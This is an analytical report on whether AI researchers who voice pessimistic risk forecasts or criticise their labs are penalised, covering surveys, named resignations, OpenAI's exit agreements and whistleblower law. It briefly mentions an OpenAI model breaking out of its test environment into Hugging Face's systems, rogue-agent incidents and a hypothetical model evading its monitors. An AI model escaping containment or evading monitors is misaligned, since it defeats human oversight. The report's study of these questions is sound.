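The five MIRI employees raised the overall average from about 35 to 40 percent. The 17 people who left their employer blank (last row) gave higher estimates than those who named an employer other than MIRI, as we would expect if pessimists were more anxious about being identified. But some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI, and the groups are small, so this is only weak evidence.

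The organiser had long suspected that public estimates run too low. He thought that someone who calls a risk likely comes across as a crank, while someone who calls it unlikely but worth worrying about comes across as a sober scientist. One reader of the results recalled two conversations with people he expected to be put off, in which he gave lower chances of advanced AI arriving soon than he normally would. He noticed only afterwards. Another reader pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than this one, and that pressure on public statements can't explain a difference between anonymous surveys.

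Social pressure could also have raised the estimates. The organiser acknowledged that respondents knew he considered the risk high and might have shifted their answers towards his. A second survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents, found a median estimate of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Hardly any of its respondents were MIRI staff, and it offered fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look more normal.

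In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent, and nine people said 70 percent or more. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what experts think, though it is useful for judging what a researcher at the summit would hear from her colleagues. An estimate of 25 percent would be unremarkable there but well above the median at a machine-learning conference.

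### What company staff say about speaking up

None of these surveys included questions about fear. The closest evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), a Berlin non-profit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns. In 2025 it ran an anonymous survey of staff at frontier laboratories. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI had first shared survey links for each company through its own network, and then publicly called for responses.

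According to Koch, 55 percent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Over 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. Every respondent doubted that government would understand a report or act on it.

Much of this could keep people silent even if they didn't fear punishment. An engineer who can't tell whether a test result is alarming, and who expects regulators to ignore it, has little reason to report it even if her job is safe. There is also some evidence of fear. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for companies to publish their policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another insider found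 it uncomfortable even to ask what the procedures were.

Koch gave percentages rather than numbers of people, and a unanimous result usually means the sample is small or like-minded. He also said there is very little data on how often companies retaliate. His respondents' fears may be accurate, or they may be exaggerated in the way Morrison and Milliken would predict.

Recruitment is a bigger problem than sample size. Respondents who come through a network or a public call select themselves, and they can tell from AIWI's name what the survey is about. Employees with a grievance may be eager to respond, while frightened ones may not dare to open the link. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff fear that criticising it would harm them, a survey answered by 100 people could find that fear in all of them or none, depending on who responds.

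| Who is keener to answer | Fearful staff who reply | Other staff who reply | Share of replies that report fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 30 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 30% |
| Staff without fear | 9 of 300 | 91 of 700 | 9% |
| Fearful staff | 60 of 300 | 40 of 700 | 60% |

In every row, the response rate is 10 percent and the true share of fearful staff is 30 percent. Nobody could tell from the replies alone which row applied. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would not help, because it would reproduce the same distortion more precisely. A vague invitation, like the one AI Impacts used, would help, as would following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

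Self-selection can strongly affect the results of surveys on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, though the question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

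AIWI has since opened a second anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which should reassure frightened staff but will make it harder to compare companies. AIWI says it will publish a report.

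Companies can also make their staff hard to reach. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says that it approached one AI company's employees during its campaign for published policies, and that the company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

### The question nobody has asked

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they faced any penalty for stating a pessimistic forecast, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured self-censorship among safety researchers. The AIWI surveys come closest, but they concern reports of wrongdoing or danger at a particular company, and a researcher can have a p(doom) of 60 percent without having anything of that kind to report.

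A useful survey would ask about career events before it mentioned forecasts. Otherwise, people who had suffered a setback would be tempted to blame it on their forecast. The survey would first ask everyone whether, in the past three years, they had lost a project, been turned down for a promotion or grant, stopped receiving invitations to meetings, or left a job under pressure. It would also ask about gains, such as job offers and speaking invitations. It would then ask for their private estimate of the risk, the figure they last gave in public, and whether they had criticised their own employer.

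The main comparison would be between pessimists who had spoken publicly and pessimists who had kept quiet. Optimists who had spoken publicly should also be compared, because publicity may bring trouble whatever a person says. Respondents whose public estimate of risk was lower than their private one could then explain why. The possible answers should include fear of consequences, doubt about the estimate, and the belief that nobody would listen.

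The sample would have to include former staff. Otherwise it would miss anyone who had been forced out, and the laboratory that punished critics most thoroughly would look the safest. The organisers would need staff lists going back several years. Companies are unlikely to hand these over, but public profiles and the author lists of papers could supply many of the names.

Even then, the field may be too small for a survey to detect a modest penalty. Suppose that 10 percent of quiet pessimists and 20 percent of outspoken ones suffered a setback. The survey would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. McAleese counted only about 600 full-time technical safety staff worldwide, many of whom are not pessimists or would not reply. If the outspoken group's rate were 30 percent, about 62 people in each group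 would be enough, so a well-run survey could detect a penalty that severe.

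## Researchers who resigned, what it cost them and where they went

No survey has measured whether outspoken pessimists fare worse, so much of the evidence comes from people who left their jobs and said why. The table covers nine of them, who all gave the dangers of AI, or their employer's handling of those dangers, as a reason for leaving.

| Person, employer and date | What they said | Kind of statement | What they gave up or risked | What came next |
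|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | He wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which had acted "very responsibly" | General forecast | A part-time post at the age of 75 | Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024; public speaking |
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | He did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI" | Criticism of own laboratory | A research job of about three years | Senate testimony in September 2024; later work unclear |
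| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Criticism and general forecast | Vested equity, which he risked | Leads a non-profit |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Criticism | Joint leadership of a large safety team | Joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | No frontier laboratory was ready for AI that matches people, and nor was the world | Criticism and general forecast | A senior advisory post after six years | Founded a non-profit |
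| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | General forecast, with mild criticism | A senior safety research post | Planned to study poetry |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Google had broken its pledge on autonomous weapons | Criticism, with some disclosure | A salary, with no new job arranged | Unemployed, then independent research |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" | Criticism and general forecast | Equity that would have vested two months later | Campaigns for regulation; no new employer announced |
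| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" | Criticism | A safety post after three and a half years | Essay and interviews; no new employer announced |

Only Hinton limited himself to a general forecast. He praised Google as he left, so the company had little to resent. His standing doesn't seem to have suffered. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists him among the experts due to brief senators that September. A junior researcher can't infer much from his example, because he already held a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and had been at Google for a decade, according to TechPowerUp.

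Brundage criticised OpenAI but left on friendly terms. He said he could publish more freely outside the company, and OpenAI offered to support his work. He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent audits of frontier laboratories.

Robinson was blunter, arguing in The Atlantic that the rush from one OpenAI launch to the next left too little room for care. He had written the safety reports for 12 of those launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that he wanted laboratories to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The journalist Ezra Klein soon interviewed Robinson, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* noted, but publicity in the first weeks is weak evidence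 of his job prospects.

Sharma said he wanted to return to Britain and perhaps take a poetry degree, so his absence from AI research isn't evidence that employers rejected him. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week that month, for varying reasons. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, so she is not in the table.

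### Kokotajlo and the agreement he didn't sign

Part of Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely. He was far more pessimistic than most researchers, and soon after leaving he put his p(doom) at 70 percent.

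OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, and those who refused stood to lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million and estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo doesn't appear to have lost his vested equity. Journalists reported the exit terms in May 2024, and within days OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But when he made his decision in April, he had good reason to expect the loss, as did any colleague thinking of following him. A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and its effect would then not appear in a record of what people lost.

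That June, Kokotajlo and Saunders signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns in public. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the resulting systems.

On 30 September 2026 he testified before a Senate subcommittee. He criticised OpenAI, saying it had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI agents and had allowed METR six days on the premises. Five days later he testified to New York City Council under subpoena.

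Kokotajlo probably earns less than he would have at OpenAI, but he has more public influence. Senators now ask to hear his forecasts, which he used to make for a single company. We can't tell how much of this influence comes from his pessimism, his criticism of OpenAI, or the publicity over his refusal to sign. His earlier forecasts may have helped too, if people thought they were accurate.

### Leike's move to a rival

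Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Explaining his resignation in posts on 17 May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn reported his criticism in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

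Eleven days after those posts, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic to continue the kind of research he had done at OpenAI.

Anthropic evidently didn't mind that Leike had just criticised his last company in front of millions of people, though another employer might have worried that he would do it again. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI too, and it presented itself as the more careful company, so his complaint may even have counted in his favour. He was also one of the best-known alignment researchers in the world, and Anthropic would probably have wanted him even if he had left without criticising OpenAI.

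The same route is harder for someone who criticises the whole industry. A researcher who calls every frontier laboratory reckless has ruled out most employers that could offer her similar work, or would at least find it awkward to join one. Turner wrote that he had not gone to another AI company, and Coxon criticised both laboratories where he had worked.

### Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon was 27 and little known when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on alignment. He had been at the company for only four months. The headline of Huamani's report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), puts his time there at three years, but in the report itself, that figure also covers his time at OpenAI.

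Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview the day after he resigned, reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, because Anthropic required staff to stay six months first. If his grant vested evenly over four years, as is common at technology companies, two more months would have earned him an eighth of it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which could have made that equity easy to sell.

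Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and he owned no Anthropic shares. But he did hold equity in OpenAI, a competitor, so he wasn't financially neutral about the industry. He had accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, though, and stricter regulation could lower the value of those shares. The equity matters mainly because owning part of one valuable company can make it easier to afford leaving another.

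Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His first post reported that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but didn't give a probability of his own.

Several Anthropic colleagues publicly backed Coxon. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that, days later, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. By October Izaguirre was calling Coxon a leading voice for regulation.

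Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City Council, then invited Coxon to a hearing on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). He testified in person on 5 October, now making a forecast of his own. He told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He added that this could end in human extinction, but did not say how likely that was. In *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026), Stan notes that Coxon appeared voluntarily, whereas Kokotajlo and Turner were under subpoena.

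Coxon does not seem to have announced a new job by early December. Three months is too short to call that a penalty, especially as he may not be looking for work. He has gained a lot of attention, but we don't yet know whether he can turn it into a career, or how an AI company would respond if he applied.

### Costs that employers imposed and costs that people chose

Very few of the losses in the table are penalties that an employer imposed after someone spoke. The clearest candidate is OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity, but it applied to any departing employee who refused to sign, whatever their views on AI risk. The threat was meant to deter future criticism, so it is better described as an attempt to enforce loyalty than as retaliation for a forecast.

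Coxon chose to give up his shares. Anthropic's waiting period would have cost him the same amount if he had left without explanation for an unrelated job. Turner likewise gave up his salary by resigning. These sacrifices are good evidence of how strongly the two men felt, but they don't show that either employer punished anyone.

In the harder cases, the employer made the job worse before the person resigned. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, reports that the team received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

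The shortfall could have been a loyalty penalty if managers withheld computing power because Leike kept arguing with them. But OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted it for products, which would explain the shortfall even if managers didn't hold his arguments against him. To tell which, we would need to know whether uncritical teams also failed to get what managers had promised them, or whether Leike's share fell after particular arguments.

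Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Brundage's wish to publish more freely is consistent with Kokotajlo's account. A researcher who can't publish loses some of her reputation outside the company, which makes it harder to find another job.

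How much money researchers give up by resigning also depends on when they leave. Axios pointed out that researchers who had resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Anyone who can wait for a vesting date has a reason to do so, and waiting makes resigning look cheaper than it would be for a recent recruit. Coxon is the only person in the table known to have left just before a vesting date.

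### How many found a comparable job

Of the nine, only Leike is known to have moved directly to similar work at another frontier laboratory. Kokotajlo and Brundage now run their own organisations, where they probably have more freedom and less money than at OpenAI. If we include them, three of the nine moved to comparable or better posts.

Not all of the other six were looking for one, however. Hinton was close to retirement, and Sharma said he wanted to do something else. Coxon and Robinson left too recently to judge. Of the five people whose later careers are informative, three found comparable or better posts. Saunders' position is unclear. Turner wrote in his account of leaving that he was unemployed, though he also described himself as an independent alignment researcher.

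Three of the five researchers did well after their public criticism, which is reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and the count would rise to four if Saunders has a good post. All three left OpenAI in 2024, when fewer people had resigned in this way and there was a new non-profit sector to build. Someone who resigns in 2027 may find more organisations willing to hire critics, but also more critics competing for the jobs.

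None of the people who clearly found good positions after resigning had made only a general forecast, so their careers don't show how a high p(doom) alone affects a job search. Only Hinton could have provided that evidence, but he did not need another job.

### The people missing from the table

Most safety researchers who leave do not write an essay about it. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left, reducing the group from roughly 30 to about 16. He suspected that many of the others who left shared his worries, but he could not speak for all of them. At most three of those 14 or so people appear in the table.

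Studying the careers of those other 11 would be much more useful than studying another famous resignation, because it would show whether people who left quietly found good jobs faster than people who spoke out. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

The table also omits researchers who agreed with Leike or Coxon and kept their jobs by saying nothing. Some may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside, and others because they had a mortgage, a visa tied to the employer, or unvested equity.

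The table may also be missing less well-known people who did speak. Coxon was unknown until his posts spread. An equally worried engineer whose farewell reached 400 people might have had trouble finding work afterwards, and the table would not include her. This selection effect probably makes public resignation look safer than it is for an ordinary employee.

### Failed dissent or an ordinary career move

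Critics of the laboratories often treat a resignation as proof that objecting from inside didn't work. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, took this view after Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in the same week. The view fits Leike well because he said he had argued with the leadership for a long time. Sutskever is a weaker example, since he said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and he soon founded a competing company.

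Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed account of failed dissent. He spent months opposing a contract that he believed would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures and sent them to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed them to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff did a first review, but the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed the deal a few weeks later, and Turner found out from a Signal group at 11:45 at night.

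As far as Turner's account shows, nobody punished him for any of this, and Google carried on without him. He had also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, because losing Dean would have hurt the company far more than losing Turner. Hirschman's theory predicts that managers listen to complaints from people whose exit would hurt the company. Turner guessed that Dean never made the threat, but he did not know, and he acknowledged that Hassabis's presence might have averted something worse. His account gives one side of the dispute and includes internal details that Google might regard as confidential.

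Other departures don't fit this reading well. Hinton had no complaint about Google. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, hardly long enough to try all its internal channels, and he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. His resignation seems more like a refusal to take part than the end of a long argument.

These people may also have just been changing jobs in an industry where that is common. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes two prominent Google DeepMind researchers leaving within days of each other that June. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring him and part of his team back. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, went to Anthropic. Companies compete so hard for staff that a researcher who leaves over safety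 can expect good offers, even from rivals that don't share the researcher's criticism.

Apart from Leike's public posts, his move looks much like that of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Schulman joined Anthropic less than three months after Leike did, also to concentrate on alignment. He said that a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He moved to another start-up within about six months. If Leike had said nothing, his departure might have looked just as routine, and outsiders would have had no reason to connect it with safety.

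Career ambition is a much less convincing motive for people who gave up money or had no job to go to. Someone who just wanted a better job would not leave two months before his shares vested, as Coxon did, or refuse to sign an agreement that would protect most of his family's wealth, as Kokotajlo did. Turner had no new employer. Unless they expected fame to repay them, which would have been a reckless bet for Kokotajlo in April 2024, the simplest explanation is that they meant what they said, though they may still have misjudged their employers. We also cannot infer from the competition to hire researchers how a laboratory treats critics who want to stay.

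## Exit agreements, company policies and whistleblower law

Outsiders can rarely prove why a manager sidelined a critic. A contract is better evidence because it states the penalty for criticism in advance. In the papers that OpenAI gave departing employees until May 2024, the penalty was losing all the equity they had earned.

### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

OpenAI's exit papers began with a letter confirming the resignation. Under the version used in 2024, anyone with vested units, the company's form of equity, had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units" (OpenAI, 2024). The release was a separate contract, and in return for signing it, employees got only to keep the units that had already vested.

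She promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. She also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, and was liable if any of them told anyone else. If she broke either promise, OpenAI could demand the units back, along with damages and legal costs. Disputes would go to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

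The release also ended any legal claims she had against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. If an employee signed to keep her equity after managers had punished her for raising a concern, she could no longer sue, and the punishment would never appear in a court record.

People who signed could still give information to state and federal agencies, although they waived any money an agency might win on their behalf. The terms therefore allowed an engineer to tell a regulator about a dangerous model, but not to criticise OpenAI to a newspaper.

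The non-disparagement clause covered statements about OpenAI, so it did not forbid general forecasts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from May 2024, named Paul Christiano among the former employees who might have signed. If he did, the agreement did not stop him from publishing his estimates of AI risk in 2023, but saying that OpenAI was making a catastrophe more likely would have been much riskier.

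Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* cites pay of $300,000 in salary and about $500,000 a year in equity. On those figures, an employee with two years of vested grants would have risked about $1 million by refusing to sign the exit agreement.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future sales of them. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could usually sell their units only at occasional sales it organised, so being excluded could leave him with units that were worth little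 to him.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

Piper (2024) revealed the terms in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". He said he had not known about the provision and should have.

No confirmed case contradicts the first statement. Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox, so OpenAI had few occasions to cancel anything.

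Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. On 22 May Vox published further documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". This second power also affected current staff, because an employee dismissed for speaking out could lose her vested equity along with her job.

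Jason Kwon, the general counsel, had signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI representatives were citing the threat to equity in emails that spring, so at least part of the company knew about the provision and was using it. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign a lot of documents.

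OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it would release former employees from existing ones unless the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Asked about the threat to exclude people from sales, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". It didn't answer whether they could sell if they hadn't signed.

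Outsiders could easily have taken the silence of hundreds of former OpenAI staff for contentment, because it was hard to tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom five had publicly reported being released. One former employee commented that the company had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning it, so at first he didn't feel able to announce his release. The post included a request for anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make other people's silence more informative.

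The contract may have influenced people less than its wording suggests. A former OpenAI employee at the testing non-profit METR replied to the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, because these rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company. They also described informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Dropping a non-disparagement clause removes neither the confidentiality agreements nor the informal pressure. This is one person's account, but METR needs laboratories' cooperation, so its staff are well placed to notice such pressure.

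### Anthropic and the other laboratories

In July 2024 McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company too had used non-disparagement clauses, which it included by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report.

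This differs substantially from OpenAI's terms because severance is normally extra money that a company offers to a departing employee. An employee who keeps her right to criticise loses a payment she hasn't yet earned, but she doesn't have to hand back past pay.

McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements. He also regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A commenter disputed this, saying the agreements they had seen clearly told employees never to reveal the clause. If the commenter is right, Anthropic's secrecy was as strict as OpenAI's, though the money at stake was different.

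McCandlish also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. An employee can use it to report that Anthropic skipped a required test, but she has no breach to report if she thinks Anthropic is following the policy and the policy is inadequate.

Much less is known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where no comparable set of documents seems to have leaked. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause at least once. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir after Meta invoked the clause in her severance agreement. Her memoir was not about AI risk, but the order gave safety researchers at Meta reason to check their own contracts for a similar clause.

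### Why whistleblower law rarely covers a forecast

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. A researcher who predicts that AI will kill everyone isn't reporting a violation. A researcher who says her laboratory has no plan for aligning superintelligence isn't reporting one either, because no American law requires a company to have a workable plan before it tries to build superintelligence.

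American employers can generally dismiss people for almost any reason, including a published opinion, unless a specific protection applies. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. California is a partial exception because its Labor Code prohibits employers from controlling their workers' political activities. A researcher who used her forecast to campaign for a treaty might have a claim there, but one who only stated her forecast probably would not.

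Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the gap with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected her. (Koch founded AIWI, so he has an interest in stronger laws, but the example doesn't depend on that.)

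Federal government employees have broader protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The best-known test of that phrase involved Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling The Washington Post that understaffing was putting the public at risk. In 2010 a federal appeals court listed factors for judging whether a danger qualifies: how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back the following year.

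A 30 percent forecast of extinction would do well on likelihood and seriousness, but it would probably fail on specificity because it doesn't identify anything a particular organisation is doing, such as leaving a post unstaffed or skipping a test.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which addressed this gap. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. This is a small piece of evidence that OpenAI's staff were afraid of being identified, even after the company had apologised for its exit agreements.

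The letter asked companies to accept four principles voluntarily. Companies would neither enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk nor withhold vested equity in retaliation for such criticism. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not punish someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

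Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details about what they had seen. The complaint is fair, but confidentiality agreements forbid disclosing those details. A researcher who obeys her agreement can only warn in general terms, which gives readers less reason to believe her even if her evidence is strong.

### State, federal and European protections

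A California law, SB 53, partly meets the letter's demands. It took effect in January 2026 and bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people with the relevant authority at the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

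The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An alignment researcher who runs safety tests would probably qualify, but someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not.

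The threshold also excludes serious dangers. If a tester found a flaw that could let an attacker shut down a hospital, killing about 20 people and costing $50 million, the danger would fall well short of California's definition of a catastrophe, though most people would call it substantial and specific. New York's law uses a broader standard, close to "substantial and specific danger." In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices (2026)*.

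U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply the broader standard to AI employees nationwide. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation. The bill would also stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, which OpenAI's exit papers required. Twenty-two groups wrote in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

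The bill had made no progress by June 2026, more than a year after it went to committee. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September POGO, a government watchdog, reported that the Senate's defence bill had since failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46. POGO noted that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's version, which would make it much harder for the amendment to become law.

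A separate June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state law for three years, so employees in California and New York would need to check whether they were gaining or losing protection. In July the sponsors introduced a successor to part of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk. It went to committee on 23 July.

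In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they prefer. The EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered such reports since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it still requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules or is likely to break them.

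### How two researchers would fare

Two hypothetical researchers work at a frontier laboratory. The first publishes an essay in which she estimates a 30 percent chance of human extinction from AI, without mentioning her employer. The second gives an outside evaluator unpublished test results, without permission, because they show a model evading its monitors. The table shows whether each protection would cover them if their employer fired them for these actions.

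| Protection | Publishes a 30 percent forecast | Gives test results to an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn principles (voluntary) | Yes | Probably, if the company has no adequate channel of its own |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, but possibly if she went to the attorney general |
| New York law | No | No, but possibly if she went to a public agency |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | No | No, but probably if she went to Congress or the Justice Department |
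| EU whistleblower directive | No | Only if the results suggest a breach, and normally only if she went to the authorities |

No law in the table would protect the forecaster. Even if she sent her essay to the attorney general instead of publishing it, she would be reporting an opinion about AI rather than a danger her employer had created. Only the voluntary principles cover her, and her employer hasn't adopted them, so she can't enforce them in court.

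For the second researcher, the outcome depends mostly on who receives the results. The law could protect her if she sends them to a prosecutor, but she could be fired for sending the same file to an evaluator, who may be far better able to understand it. The law may protect reports to government, but AIWI's survey respondents doubted that government would understand a report or act on it.

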